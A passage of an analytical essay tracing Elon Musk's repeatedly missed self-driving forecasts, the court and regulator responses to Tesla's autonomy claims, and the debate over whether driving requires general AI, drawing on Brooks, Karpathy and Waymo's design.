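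Musk often allowed for regulatory delays in his forecasts, but such delays don't explain the misses. The same order describes evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California, its home market for most of the period. In 2020 Tesla told the state that its software for city streets would remain at Level 2. None of the eight missed forecasts appears to have concerned a finished system waiting for a permit.

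One of Musk's most important claims is not in the table because it had no deadline. From October 2016 until August 2024, Tesla's website said its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In April 2026, Musk admitted that HW3 was inadequate. His admission applied to millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026).

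### The promised date moves with the calendar

Six of the forecasts in the table promise that Teslas in general will drive without human supervision, whether as private cars or as taxis. (The January 2025 forecast concerned one small service.) Musk made a seventh in December 2026. Their lead times, from the day he spoke to the deadline, are:

| Made | Promised for | Lead time, months |
| --- | --- | --- |
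| December 2015 | December 2017 | 24 |
| April 2017 | April 2019 | 24 |
| April 2019 | End of 2020 | 20 |
| December 2020 | End of 2021 | 13 |
| July 2023 | End of 2023 | 6 |
| October 2024 | End of 2025 | 15 |
| December 2026 | End of 2027 | 13 |

The median is 15 months. In the 11 years between the first forecast and the last, the promised date slipped by ten years. A line fitted through all seven forecasts gives nearly the same rate, a slip of almost 11 months a year.

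Musk's later forecasts kept placing autonomy about a year or two away. They did not settle on one date, as they would have if he had been closing in on the right answer. His most cautious forecast, made in October 2014, was also too early. He expected that by 2023 people could get into a car, fall asleep and wake up at their destination. A little over a year later, he had shortened the wait from nine years to two.

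### From half the population to eight markets

Tesla's forecasts for its taxi service followed a similar course over a shorter period. In July 2025 Musk said, "We'll probably have autonomous ride-hailing in about half the population" of the United States by the end of the year, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026). He called this a goal that depended on regulators. By October the plan was to operate in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by year-end, CBT News reported. Tesla ended 2025 operating in two, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car carrying passengers.

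In January 2026 Tesla told investors that it would open its ride service in seven more areas by the middle of the year. Only Dallas and Houston opened on time. Miami, Tampa and Orlando followed in July, and Las Vegas and Phoenix had still not opened by early December.

Executives gave several explanations on the July earnings call, which CTV News covered. Moravy said that regulations differed from city to city. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said Tesla wanted to fix operational "kinks" in a small fleet before expanding. Both reasons are sensible, but Waymo had been dealing with the same problems for years, so Tesla could have allowed for them in its forecasts. Elluswamy said that mileage was growing exponentially, which the following months confirmed, and that outsiders found the early part of exponential growth hard to understand.

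Several more forecasts fall due on 31 December 2026, and with less than four weeks left most of them are out of reach:

- **Millions of cars.** In April 2025 Musk predicted that millions of Teslas would be operating fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. Texas had 1,958 registered for driverless use on 4 December, so even two million would be about a thousand times as many.
- **Owners' cars in the taxi fleet.** In July 2025 he said "confidently" that owners would be able to add their cars during 2026. Tesla now expects this around the second quarter of 2027.
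- **Dozens of major cities.** In January 2026 he expected driverless Teslas in dozens of major cities, covering between a quarter and half of the country, if regulators approved. Tesla has eight markets, all in Texas and Florida.
- **Cybercab sales.** Tesla said it would start selling the car to customers by the end of 2026. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that it would sell "a few" that month and more in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla may therefore meet this one, though only just.

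### "Everywhere on Earth next year"

At the same meeting, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reported him as saying that he would be "shocked" if it did not, and that availability would depend on regulators. Ehsan pointed out that this was Musk's personal forecast, not company guidance.

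A well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on about one in a hundred of their 99% forecasts. Musk's six earlier forecasts of this kind all failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few results, gives the next one a one-in-eight chance of coming true. That may be too pessimistic, because in 2026 Tesla has driverless taxis, which it lacked when Musk made the earlier forecasts. But he is promising much more than driverless taxis in Texas. In October Elluswamy offered owners something far narrower for 2027, unsupervised driving inside the areas where Robotaxi already operates.

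The new forecast will also be hard to score, because "work" could mean that a car completes a drive in each country or that it is safe enough for its owner to sleep. Separating the technology from regulators' approval is reasonable, but if a country doesn't allow unsupervised driving, nobody outside Tesla can find out whether the software would have worked there. At the end of 2027, outsiders will at least be able to check whether private owners can stop watching the road wherever the law already allows it.

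### Rivals missed their dates too

People at Google were optimistic too. The company hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020, and Waymo did open a driverless service to the public that October, in one part of the Phoenix area. But Chris Urmson, who led Google's project until 2016, once thought driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence, according to an article in The Ringer that Brooks quoted.

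General Motors told investors in 2017 that it planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise gave its first driverless ride in November 2021. Ford planned to have a Level 4 vehicle in service by 2021 but never did. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021.

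By 2019 Urmson was running Aurora and had become more cautious. He expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual introduction over 30 to 50 years. The first forecast was right, since Waymo was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week by late 2024. The second can't be judged before about 2049. In another 2019 interview, however, he expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years. Waymo, the largest American operator, had just over 3,000 at the end of 2025.

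Brooks correctly predicted that on 31 December 2020 Tesla would have no robotaxis that met his test. Tesla first met the test in January 2026, when it began carrying customers in Austin without a monitor. Brooks also argued that a real taxi service should take people anywhere an ordinary taxi can, which Tesla's geofences still prevent.

The rivals' record makes Musk's early errors look more ordinary. Many well-informed people in 2016 expected driverless cars by about 2020. Ford and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis and Urmson lengthened his estimate, but Musk kept promising autonomy within a year or two.

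### Why the forecasts were wrong

Musk may have believed his forecasts. In July 2023 he told investors, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Fast progress also makes it easy to be too optimistic. If a car makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, and engineers double that distance every six months, then after a year it will go four times as far between mistakes, and anyone who drives it regularly will notice. But it will take more than 13 doublings, or over six and a half years, to reach a million miles between mistakes. Someone who judges by the rate of improvement may expect to get there in a year or two.

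Good demonstrations would have strengthened that belief. Musk tried new versions before most customers did, and a car that makes a mistake every few hundred miles can still impress its driver by going an hour without one. But in 2017 he told a TED audience that a car that worked 99.9% of the time would not be good enough for its driver to fall asleep. So he probably knew that a good drive did not prove a car was ready, but still underestimated how much work remained.

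Loose definitions made the missed forecasts less obvious. In 2019 Tesla used "robotaxi" to mean a car that needed nobody's attention. By the summer of 2025, it was using the name Robotaxi for cars with a human monitor and, in California, for cars with an employee in the driver's seat. Tesla also added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" in 2024. These changes help explain how Tesla could announce progress each year, but not why Musk's original dates were wrong.

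Musk also had strong commercial reasons to give early dates. Tesla sold Full Self-Driving in advance, for up to $15,000. If about 300,000 owners of HW3 cars bought it, they paid at most $4.5 billion. The share price matters far more. Tesla's shares were down 13% during trading the day after the cautious earnings call in July 2026, a fall that the slow robotaxi rollout probably helped cause, according to CTV News. A 13% fall from the company's value in December, which Ehsan put at $1.68 trillion, would be a loss of about $218 billion.

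Musk's motive does not prove he was dishonest, because optimism would produce errors in the same direction as self-interest. Tesla engineers' statements at the time are better evidence. In March 2021 one of them told California officials that Musk's forecast did not match engineering reality. From then on, Musk was either ignoring what his own staff knew or disagreeing with it.

Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, concluded in *Is Elon Musk delusional or lying about Tesla 'Full Self-Driving'?* that it was "a little of both". In his view, Musk sometimes believes autonomy is close and is also willing to mislead people about how far Tesla has got. That seems about right for the years since 2021. Lambert also predicted in the article that Tesla would hire thousands of drivers so that it could claim a bigger service than Waymo's, but Tesla expanded mostly without drivers.

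### How courts and regulators have treated the claims

Companies have more leeway under American law for forecasts than for statements about what a product can do now. In February 2023 investors sued Tesla, alleging that Musk had committed fraud by misleading them about when its cars would be autonomous. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that his statements were corporate "puffery", or vague optimism that investors should not rely on. "Highly confident" is arguably vague, but Musk also made specific forecasts, such as a million robotaxis by a named year. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could try again. Companies also have some legal protection for forecasts that come with adequate warnings.

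In accusations filed in November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that the agency had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by not acting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also argued that the case violated its right to free speech.

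An administrative judge ruled against Tesla in November 2025 and proposed suspending its licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quoted the judge as finding that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted the findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty. It suspended neither licence immediately and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot".

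Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving. It kept its licences by no longer using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that it unfairly portrays the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The court does not appear to have decided the case yet.

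#### Buyers of Full Self-Driving

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 in early 2017 for Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. He later sued, saying he had relied on claims that his car had all the necessary hardware and that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let him represent other Californian buyers in a class action. The class included only people who had bought the package before Tesla's arbitration agreement took effect in May 2017 or who had opted out of the agreement.

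The judge thought that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read about the hardware on Tesla's website, because the company sells directly to customers and does little traditional advertising. She did not think the same of the cross-country drive, which Musk had promoted mainly at a press conference and on Twitter. His 2017 post about it drew only about 300 responses.

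On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the class action, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the court found no proof that every class member had seen the hardware statement. The court ruled on whether buyers could sue together, not on whether the statement was true, and Musk had conceded six months earlier that HW3 was inadequate. However, suing alone over a few thousand dollars is rarely worthwhile. The drivers asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*, and it had apparently not replied by early December.

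#### The Florida verdict

Tesla's most expensive court defeat arose from a crash on 25 April 2019, three days after Autonomy Day. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

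In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer had argued that the name "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. The percentage doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to the name and how much to the car's design.

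The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, Claims Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in July business-backed groups filed arguments in its support. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment and that the jury blamed the driver more than Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry.

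## Whether self-driving needed general AI

Musk kept predicting self-driving within a year or two, but his view of how hard it was changed a great deal. Fortune (2015) reported that in December 2015 he called it "a much easier problem than people think it is", one that thousands of people could solve in two years. In July 2020 he told an AI conference in Shanghai, by video, that there were "no fundamental challenges remaining for level five autonomy", only "many small problems". According to Gizmodo Australia, he was "absolutely confident" that the hardware already in Teslas was enough.

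By late April 2021, Musk was describing one very large problem instead of small ones. He wrote on Twitter that "a major part of real-world AI has to be solved" before unsupervised, general self-driving could work. He reasoned that people built the road system for eyes and brains, so a car needs an artificial version of both. Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet* reported that he had recently told investors that self-driving was "one of the hardest technical problems" that had perhaps ever existed.

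On 3 July 2021 Musk replied to a Tesla driver who had mocked his deadlines. "Generalized self-driving is a hard problem," he wrote, because it meant "solving a large part of real-world AI". He added, "Didn't expect it to be so hard, but the difficulty is obvious in retrospect" (quoted in Information Age). In a TED interview the following April he complained of "so many false dawns", when progress looks good and then hits a ceiling, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022). He also said in the interview, "We will solve it this year" (quoted in Tesla North's *Watch Elon Musk’s TED Interview from Giga Texas*, 2022).

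Musk's statements of 2020 and 2021 are closer than they look. In Shanghai, too, he spoke of a "long tail" of odd situations and said that nothing is weirder than the real world. He seems to have changed his mind about whether engineers could deal with those situations one at a time. They could do that by collecting examples of each and training the car on them, but only if the list is finite. If new situations keep appearing, the car also has to cope with ones that nobody collected.

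### "Baby AGI"

From 2023 Musk made a different claim, that Tesla's cars were a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Electrek reported that he wrote in August that Tesla might have "figured out some aspects of AGI" and that "the car has a mind". On 29 December he said that Tesla was building a "mini AGI for FSD", according to CryptoSlate's *Musk claims Tesla developing efficient ‘mini AGI’ for self-driving car future*. Fortune (2024) quoted him describing version 12 as "baby AGI", because "it has to understand reality in order to drive".

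He repeated the idea in December 2025, when he said that a car that turns light into control commands, as people do, is on the path to AGI (Deep News' *Musk Explains How Tesla's FSD Achieves "Human-Like" Driving* (2025)). On 4 March 2026 he predicted that Tesla would be one of the companies to create AGI, and probably the first to put it in a humanoid body. eWeek's *Elon Musk* took this as a reference to Optimus, Tesla's robot. Electrek (2026) was unimpressed, pointing out that in 2024 he had predicted AGI by 2025.

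When version 15 reached its first customers in November 2026, Musk said it deserved to be called superintelligence because it drove better than humans do. 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) noted that no independent test data supported this and that drivers still had to supervise the car. Even if he is right about the driving, most people use "superintelligence" to mean more than beating humans at one task, which chess computers did in the 1990s.

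### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who discuss driving and general AI tend to run three claims together:

| Claim | What would have to be true | Who has held it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving anywhere takes human-level general intelligence | Strange scenes never run out, and handling them takes broad knowledge of people and things | Some readers who commented on Brooks's 2019 essay |
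| Driving takes strong perception and prediction, but not general intelligence | Training, caution and occasional human help can cover the strange scenes | Brooks, with some doubt about Level 5; Musk in 2021, roughly |
| Solving driving produces general AI | A network that learns to drive learns how the world works, and can use that knowledge elsewhere | Musk since 2023 |

What Musk said in 2021 falls short of the claim in the top row. He said that driving required a large part of real-world AI. He has never defined that phrase exactly, but a large part of one kind of AI is less than general intelligence. His "baby AGI" remark comes closer, because there he made understanding reality a condition of driving at all.

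Brooks wrote that a self-driving car "does not need to have general human level intelligence". A reader replied that full autonomy would take "an almost complete AGI" unless somebody modified the roads. Brooks said he was "not so sure", but that he might be too optimistic. Another reader argued that a car relying on neural networks and statistical learning could never work out what to do in unfamiliar conditions.

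Whether self-driving needs general AI depends largely on whether the car must be able to drive anywhere. A car that can drive on any road in any country may need much more intelligence than a taxi that only has to work in Phoenix.

### A police officer at a crash

Suppose two cars have collided at a junction and a driverless taxi is approaching on a green light. A police officer standing in the road holds up one palm towards the taxi, looks over her shoulder, then beckons with the other hand and points to the wrong side of the centre line.

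To get past, the taxi's software has to recognise that she is an officer who can overrule the light, not a bystander waving to a friend. It has to work out whether she is beckoning the taxi or the ambulance behind it. Then it has to cross a line it should almost never cross, and keep watching her in case she changes her mind.

A company can use a geofence to keep its taxis away from snow and mountain roads, but this doesn't help much with crashes, which happen on every kind of street.

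Engineers have three main ways to deal with the officer. They can collect thousands of clips of officers directing traffic and train the network on them. This training would probably cover the standard gestures in good light, but it would not help if she shouted, "Back up and go round by the petrol station." They can add a general-purpose model that has learned about police, crashes and gestures from a huge range of text and images. Or they can have the car stop and ask a person.

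Waymo uses this situation to explain why it added its slow, Gemini-trained model, which gives the driving system "hints" about what the officer intends.

The slower model's delay matters less than it seems to, because the scenes that need the most understanding often allow the most time. At 25 miles an hour a car covers 37 feet in a second, so it can't wait that long before braking for a child who has run into the road, but that decision takes little reasoning. A car facing an officer can usually slow down or wait while the model works out what she wants. Waymo's division between a fast system and a slow one is therefore a sensible design.

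### What the early driverless taxis show

A company can run a useful driverless taxi service without general AI. Waymo opened one to the public in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with nothing like today's general models in its cars.

Waymo's service leaves open whether driving *anywhere* needs general AI, because Waymo chose the area and had staff to help. When a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an officer directing traffic and tells the car to follow her directions, a human is supplying the general intelligence. In October 2025 Karpathy, who had led Tesla's neural-network work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies had not really removed the person from the car. "We've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them," he said. He admitted that he did not know in detail how Waymo's system worked.

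How much this matters depends on how often the cars need help. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 118 miles a day (the average for Tesla's registered cars in early December 2026), would need about four hours of human attention a day if each car needed two minutes of help every 1,000 miles. The software would then be doing almost everything, with a person dealing with the occasional officer. If each car needed that help every 10 miles, the fleet would need nearly 400 hours a day, or about 50 people working eight-hour shifts, and people would be doing a substantial part of the thinking. Neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't tell exactly where in this range they fall.

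Waymo and Tesla have both since added more general knowledge to their systems. Waymo uses the Gemini-based model, and Tesla trained version 15's vision encoder partly on internet videos. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, a Canadian start-up, say their end-to-end networks are capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo and Tesla have different designs and both chose to add broad knowledge, which is decent evidence that it helps with rare scenes but weaker evidence that it is necessary. Waymo could test whether it is necessary by replaying its recordings of officers at crashes with the Gemini-based model switched off and counting how many more the car got wrong.

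### Does learning to drive produce general AI?

Musk's idea that a car has to understand reality has some merit. A network can't drive well for thousands of miles without learning that a pedestrian who walks behind a van still exists, or that a driver who edges forward is likely to pull out. Tesla uses the new encoder in its cars and in Optimus, so some of what the encoder has learned about vision may well be useful to a robot in a kitchen.

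Self-driving has mostly drawn on general AI rather than contributed to it. Tesla improved its driving encoder with general internet video, and Waymo improved its driving model with Gemini. The companies that built the most capable general models trained them largely on text, images and computer code, and driving data played little part.

A driving network can also succeed without the understanding Musk credits it with. It might stop for the officer because drivers in its training clips braked when they saw a raised palm. It need not have learned what police are for, and it could not use the same knowledge to write an accident report. The network outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, so training rewards understanding only when it improves those two numbers.

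Tesla could test whether driving teaches a network something general by training Optimus on household tasks twice, once with the driving data and once without. If the robot learned much faster with the data, that would be evidence that it does, though the system would still be far from able to do most of what people do.

### Theorems before Level 5

By late 2026 general AI models had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, but no company had a Level 5 car. Anyone who thinks of driving as something most teenagers can learn in a few months would expect the car to have come first.

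Roboticists have expected this kind of difficulty for decades. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that it is often harder to make a machine see and move like a small child than to make it do things adults find difficult. Seeing is complex, but people find it easy because the ability evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

Errors also matter much more in driving than in proving theorems. A model working on a theorem can take a day, try a thousand approaches and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. The 999 failures only use computing time. A taxi facing the officer has a few seconds, one attempt and no checker to confirm that it has interpreted her correctly. If it interprets officers correctly 999 times in 1,000 and the fleet meets 100 of them a day, it will get one wrong every ten days on average.

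So the theorems do not show that a car running the same model could drive anywhere. The lack of a Level 5 car also doesn't mean that general models can't understand the officer. A good model in 2026 could probably explain what she wants, given a short video of the scene and half a minute to think. The hard part is getting that answer quickly enough, on a computer that fits in a car, and getting it right almost every time.

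The absence of Level 5 also reflects what companies choose to build. Waymo can add another city, with plenty of customers and mapped streets, or spend years teaching its cars to handle snow-covered farm tracks for very few passengers. Even if the technology were close, Waymo would have little reason to choose the farm tracks.

### If cars are slow, is general AI far off?

In 2019 Brooks used driving to argue that general AI was a long way off. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive at least as well as a person, so general AI couldn't arrive before machines could drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, had said that driverless cars would join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that general AI would take at least that long, and probably much longer.

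Brooks was arguing against some confident forecasts. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of survey respondents expected it within 5 to 10 years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil still expected it by 2029. Eighteen people Martin Ford surveyed for a book gave an average date of 2099. Brooks, one of the 18, had said 2200, and later wished he had said 2300.

One reader took Brooks to be saying that self-driving cars were late *because* general AI did not exist. Brooks replied that he had not claimed this. His argument was only about which would arrive first.

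The argument is neat but has three weaknesses, the first of which is its date. Urmson was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread, and one reader quoted other interviews in which he expected the first small deployments within five years. Brooks fairly answered that those deployments would not be Level 5, but "gradually, over 30 to 50 years" is still a forecast of adoption, not of when a machine will first be able to drive anywhere.

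If general AI would be able to drive, its early arrival would also bring driverless cars forward. Someone who expects general AI in 2030 can accept that driving is a lower bound and conclude that Urmson's estimate was too slow. The choice between that conclusion and a later date for general AI depends on which forecast deserves more trust, and the lower bound can't settle that.

Finally, Urmson's range ends in 2069, 30 years before the average date in Ford's survey, yet Brooks called those experts "wildly optimistic" on average. The lower bound supports that criticism only when combined with his further belief that general AI would come long after self-driving. The theorems make that belief harder to hold, because machines now do things that most people would have considered much harder than driving. Brooks could reply that a system that can't drive isn't general AI, however good its mathematics.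 On that definition, general AI can't come before self-driving, but then we can infer little from its absence about what other AI systems will be able to do.

### "Where are the robotaxis?"

A simpler version of the argument became common once chatbots had made general AI seem close. Driving looks much narrower than everything a person can do, so machines should master it early. If companies still don't have a car that can drive anywhere after spending billions of dollars and more than a decade on it, with plenty of data, why expect a machine that can do almost anything within a few years?

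People who expect general AI soon have given several replies, and Tesla's and Waymo's records allow some of them to be checked.

One reply is that the cameras were inadequate. HW3 Teslas had cameras of only 1.2 megapixels, which may not have given the network clear enough images to drive well. Newer Teslas have better cameras, and the driverless taxis use them, so camera quality may explain some of the delay. It can't explain all of it, because private cars with the newer cameras still need supervision.

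Others say that self-driving companies were using old methods. For years the companies joined many small networks together with hand-written rules, while the rapid progress in AI came from training single large networks on enormous amounts of data. If this is right, driving should have improved quickly once companies switched to single large networks. Tesla's record fits this explanation, since it moved to one network for city streets in early 2024 and had taxis without monitors two years later. But Tesla also changed its computers and data over that time, and Waymo had driverless taxis long before either company had its current models.

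The small computer in the car is a better excuse than it was in 2019, since HW3 clearly could not run the networks Tesla later needed. Sceptics answer that Tesla could have put a much more expensive computer in a few test cars and shown that they needed no supervision. That would have been valuable because Tesla's share price depends so much on autonomy. But Tesla had little reason to develop a network it could not sell.

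Blaming regulation is the least convincing reply in Tesla's case, because a lack of permits does not explain its missed forecasts. Waymo did wait for permits in San Francisco, but those delays lasted months or a couple of years.

The most important reply is that driving requires more reliability than many other tasks. An AI system that makes mistakes every day can still be very useful if someone checks its work or the mistakes do little harm, but a driverless car must make far fewer. Slow progress in driving is therefore good evidence that making AI extremely reliable takes a long time, but much weaker evidence about when AI will first be able to do a task.

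### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy has made the fullest case that driving holds a lesson for the rest of AI. In June 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*, he described a ride that a friend at Google's project had given him in 2013. The car drove around Palo Alto for about 30 minutes, on highways and streets, without an intervention, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, he said, engineers were still working on it.

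He told Patel that the gap between a demonstration and a product is large in driving because failures can do so much harm. He called the work a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thought the team had got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

At that pace, each additional "nine" of reliability, meaning a tenfold drop in serious mistakes, takes roughly 20 to 30 months. Going from one serious mistake per 1,000 miles to one per million requires three more nines, or another five to seven and a half years.

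Tesla seems to have gone faster since then. In June 2025 Electrek put FSD at a few hundred miles between critical disengagements. Its estimate for version 15 in November 2026 was about 50,000 miles. If "a few hundred" means 500, that is a hundredfold improvement, or two nines, in 17 months, at least twice Karpathy's pace. Both figures are rough, and the second depends on a claim that Tesla has not explained. Karpathy was also talking about work, not time, and a company with more computing power can do the same work sooner.

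Patel reasonably objected that much of the decade went into giving cars reliable perception and some common sense, which general models now come with. A general model doesn't have to be trained specifically for a scene in which somebody is waving cars down the road. Applying AI to a new job might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

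Karpathy doubted that companies were gaining so much from general models without extra work. He said these models still had many gaps, and that a special-purpose task might even be harder because a larger system doesn't automatically acquire the skill. Waymo's account ten months later supports both men. Its general model applied useful common sense to the situation with the officer at the crash, as Patel expected, but Waymo still needed a fast system to drive and a separate check on the chosen path.

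Patel also suggested that a car's models must be tiny because it has to make decisions instantly, and guessed that they had tens of millions of parameters. His guess was far too low, since Tesla's networks already had more than a billion in 2022. But he was right that the need for instant decisions limits a car's models more than an office assistant's, which can take a minute over a question and use a data centre to answer it.

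Karpathy largely agreed with him about the cost of expansion. Adding a driverless taxi means building and maintaining another car, while another copy of a chatbot costs very little. Karpathy said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. But he thought serious software shares some of driving's problems, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He also expected other kinds of AI to face their own versions of insurance disputes, hidden human helpers and people who stop Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them.

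Karpathy will consider self-driving finished when it works at such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo's service in 15 cities and Tesla's in eight markets are far from that standard. A less demanding milestone is a driverless service that anyone can use. Waymo reached it in Phoenix about seven years after Karpathy's 2013 ride, and Tesla's first taxis without monitors came more than five years after that. Those intervals may be a reasonable guide to how long robot surgeons or automated air-traffic control will take, but they are a poor guide for AI that drafts letters, because a person can read the result before sending it.
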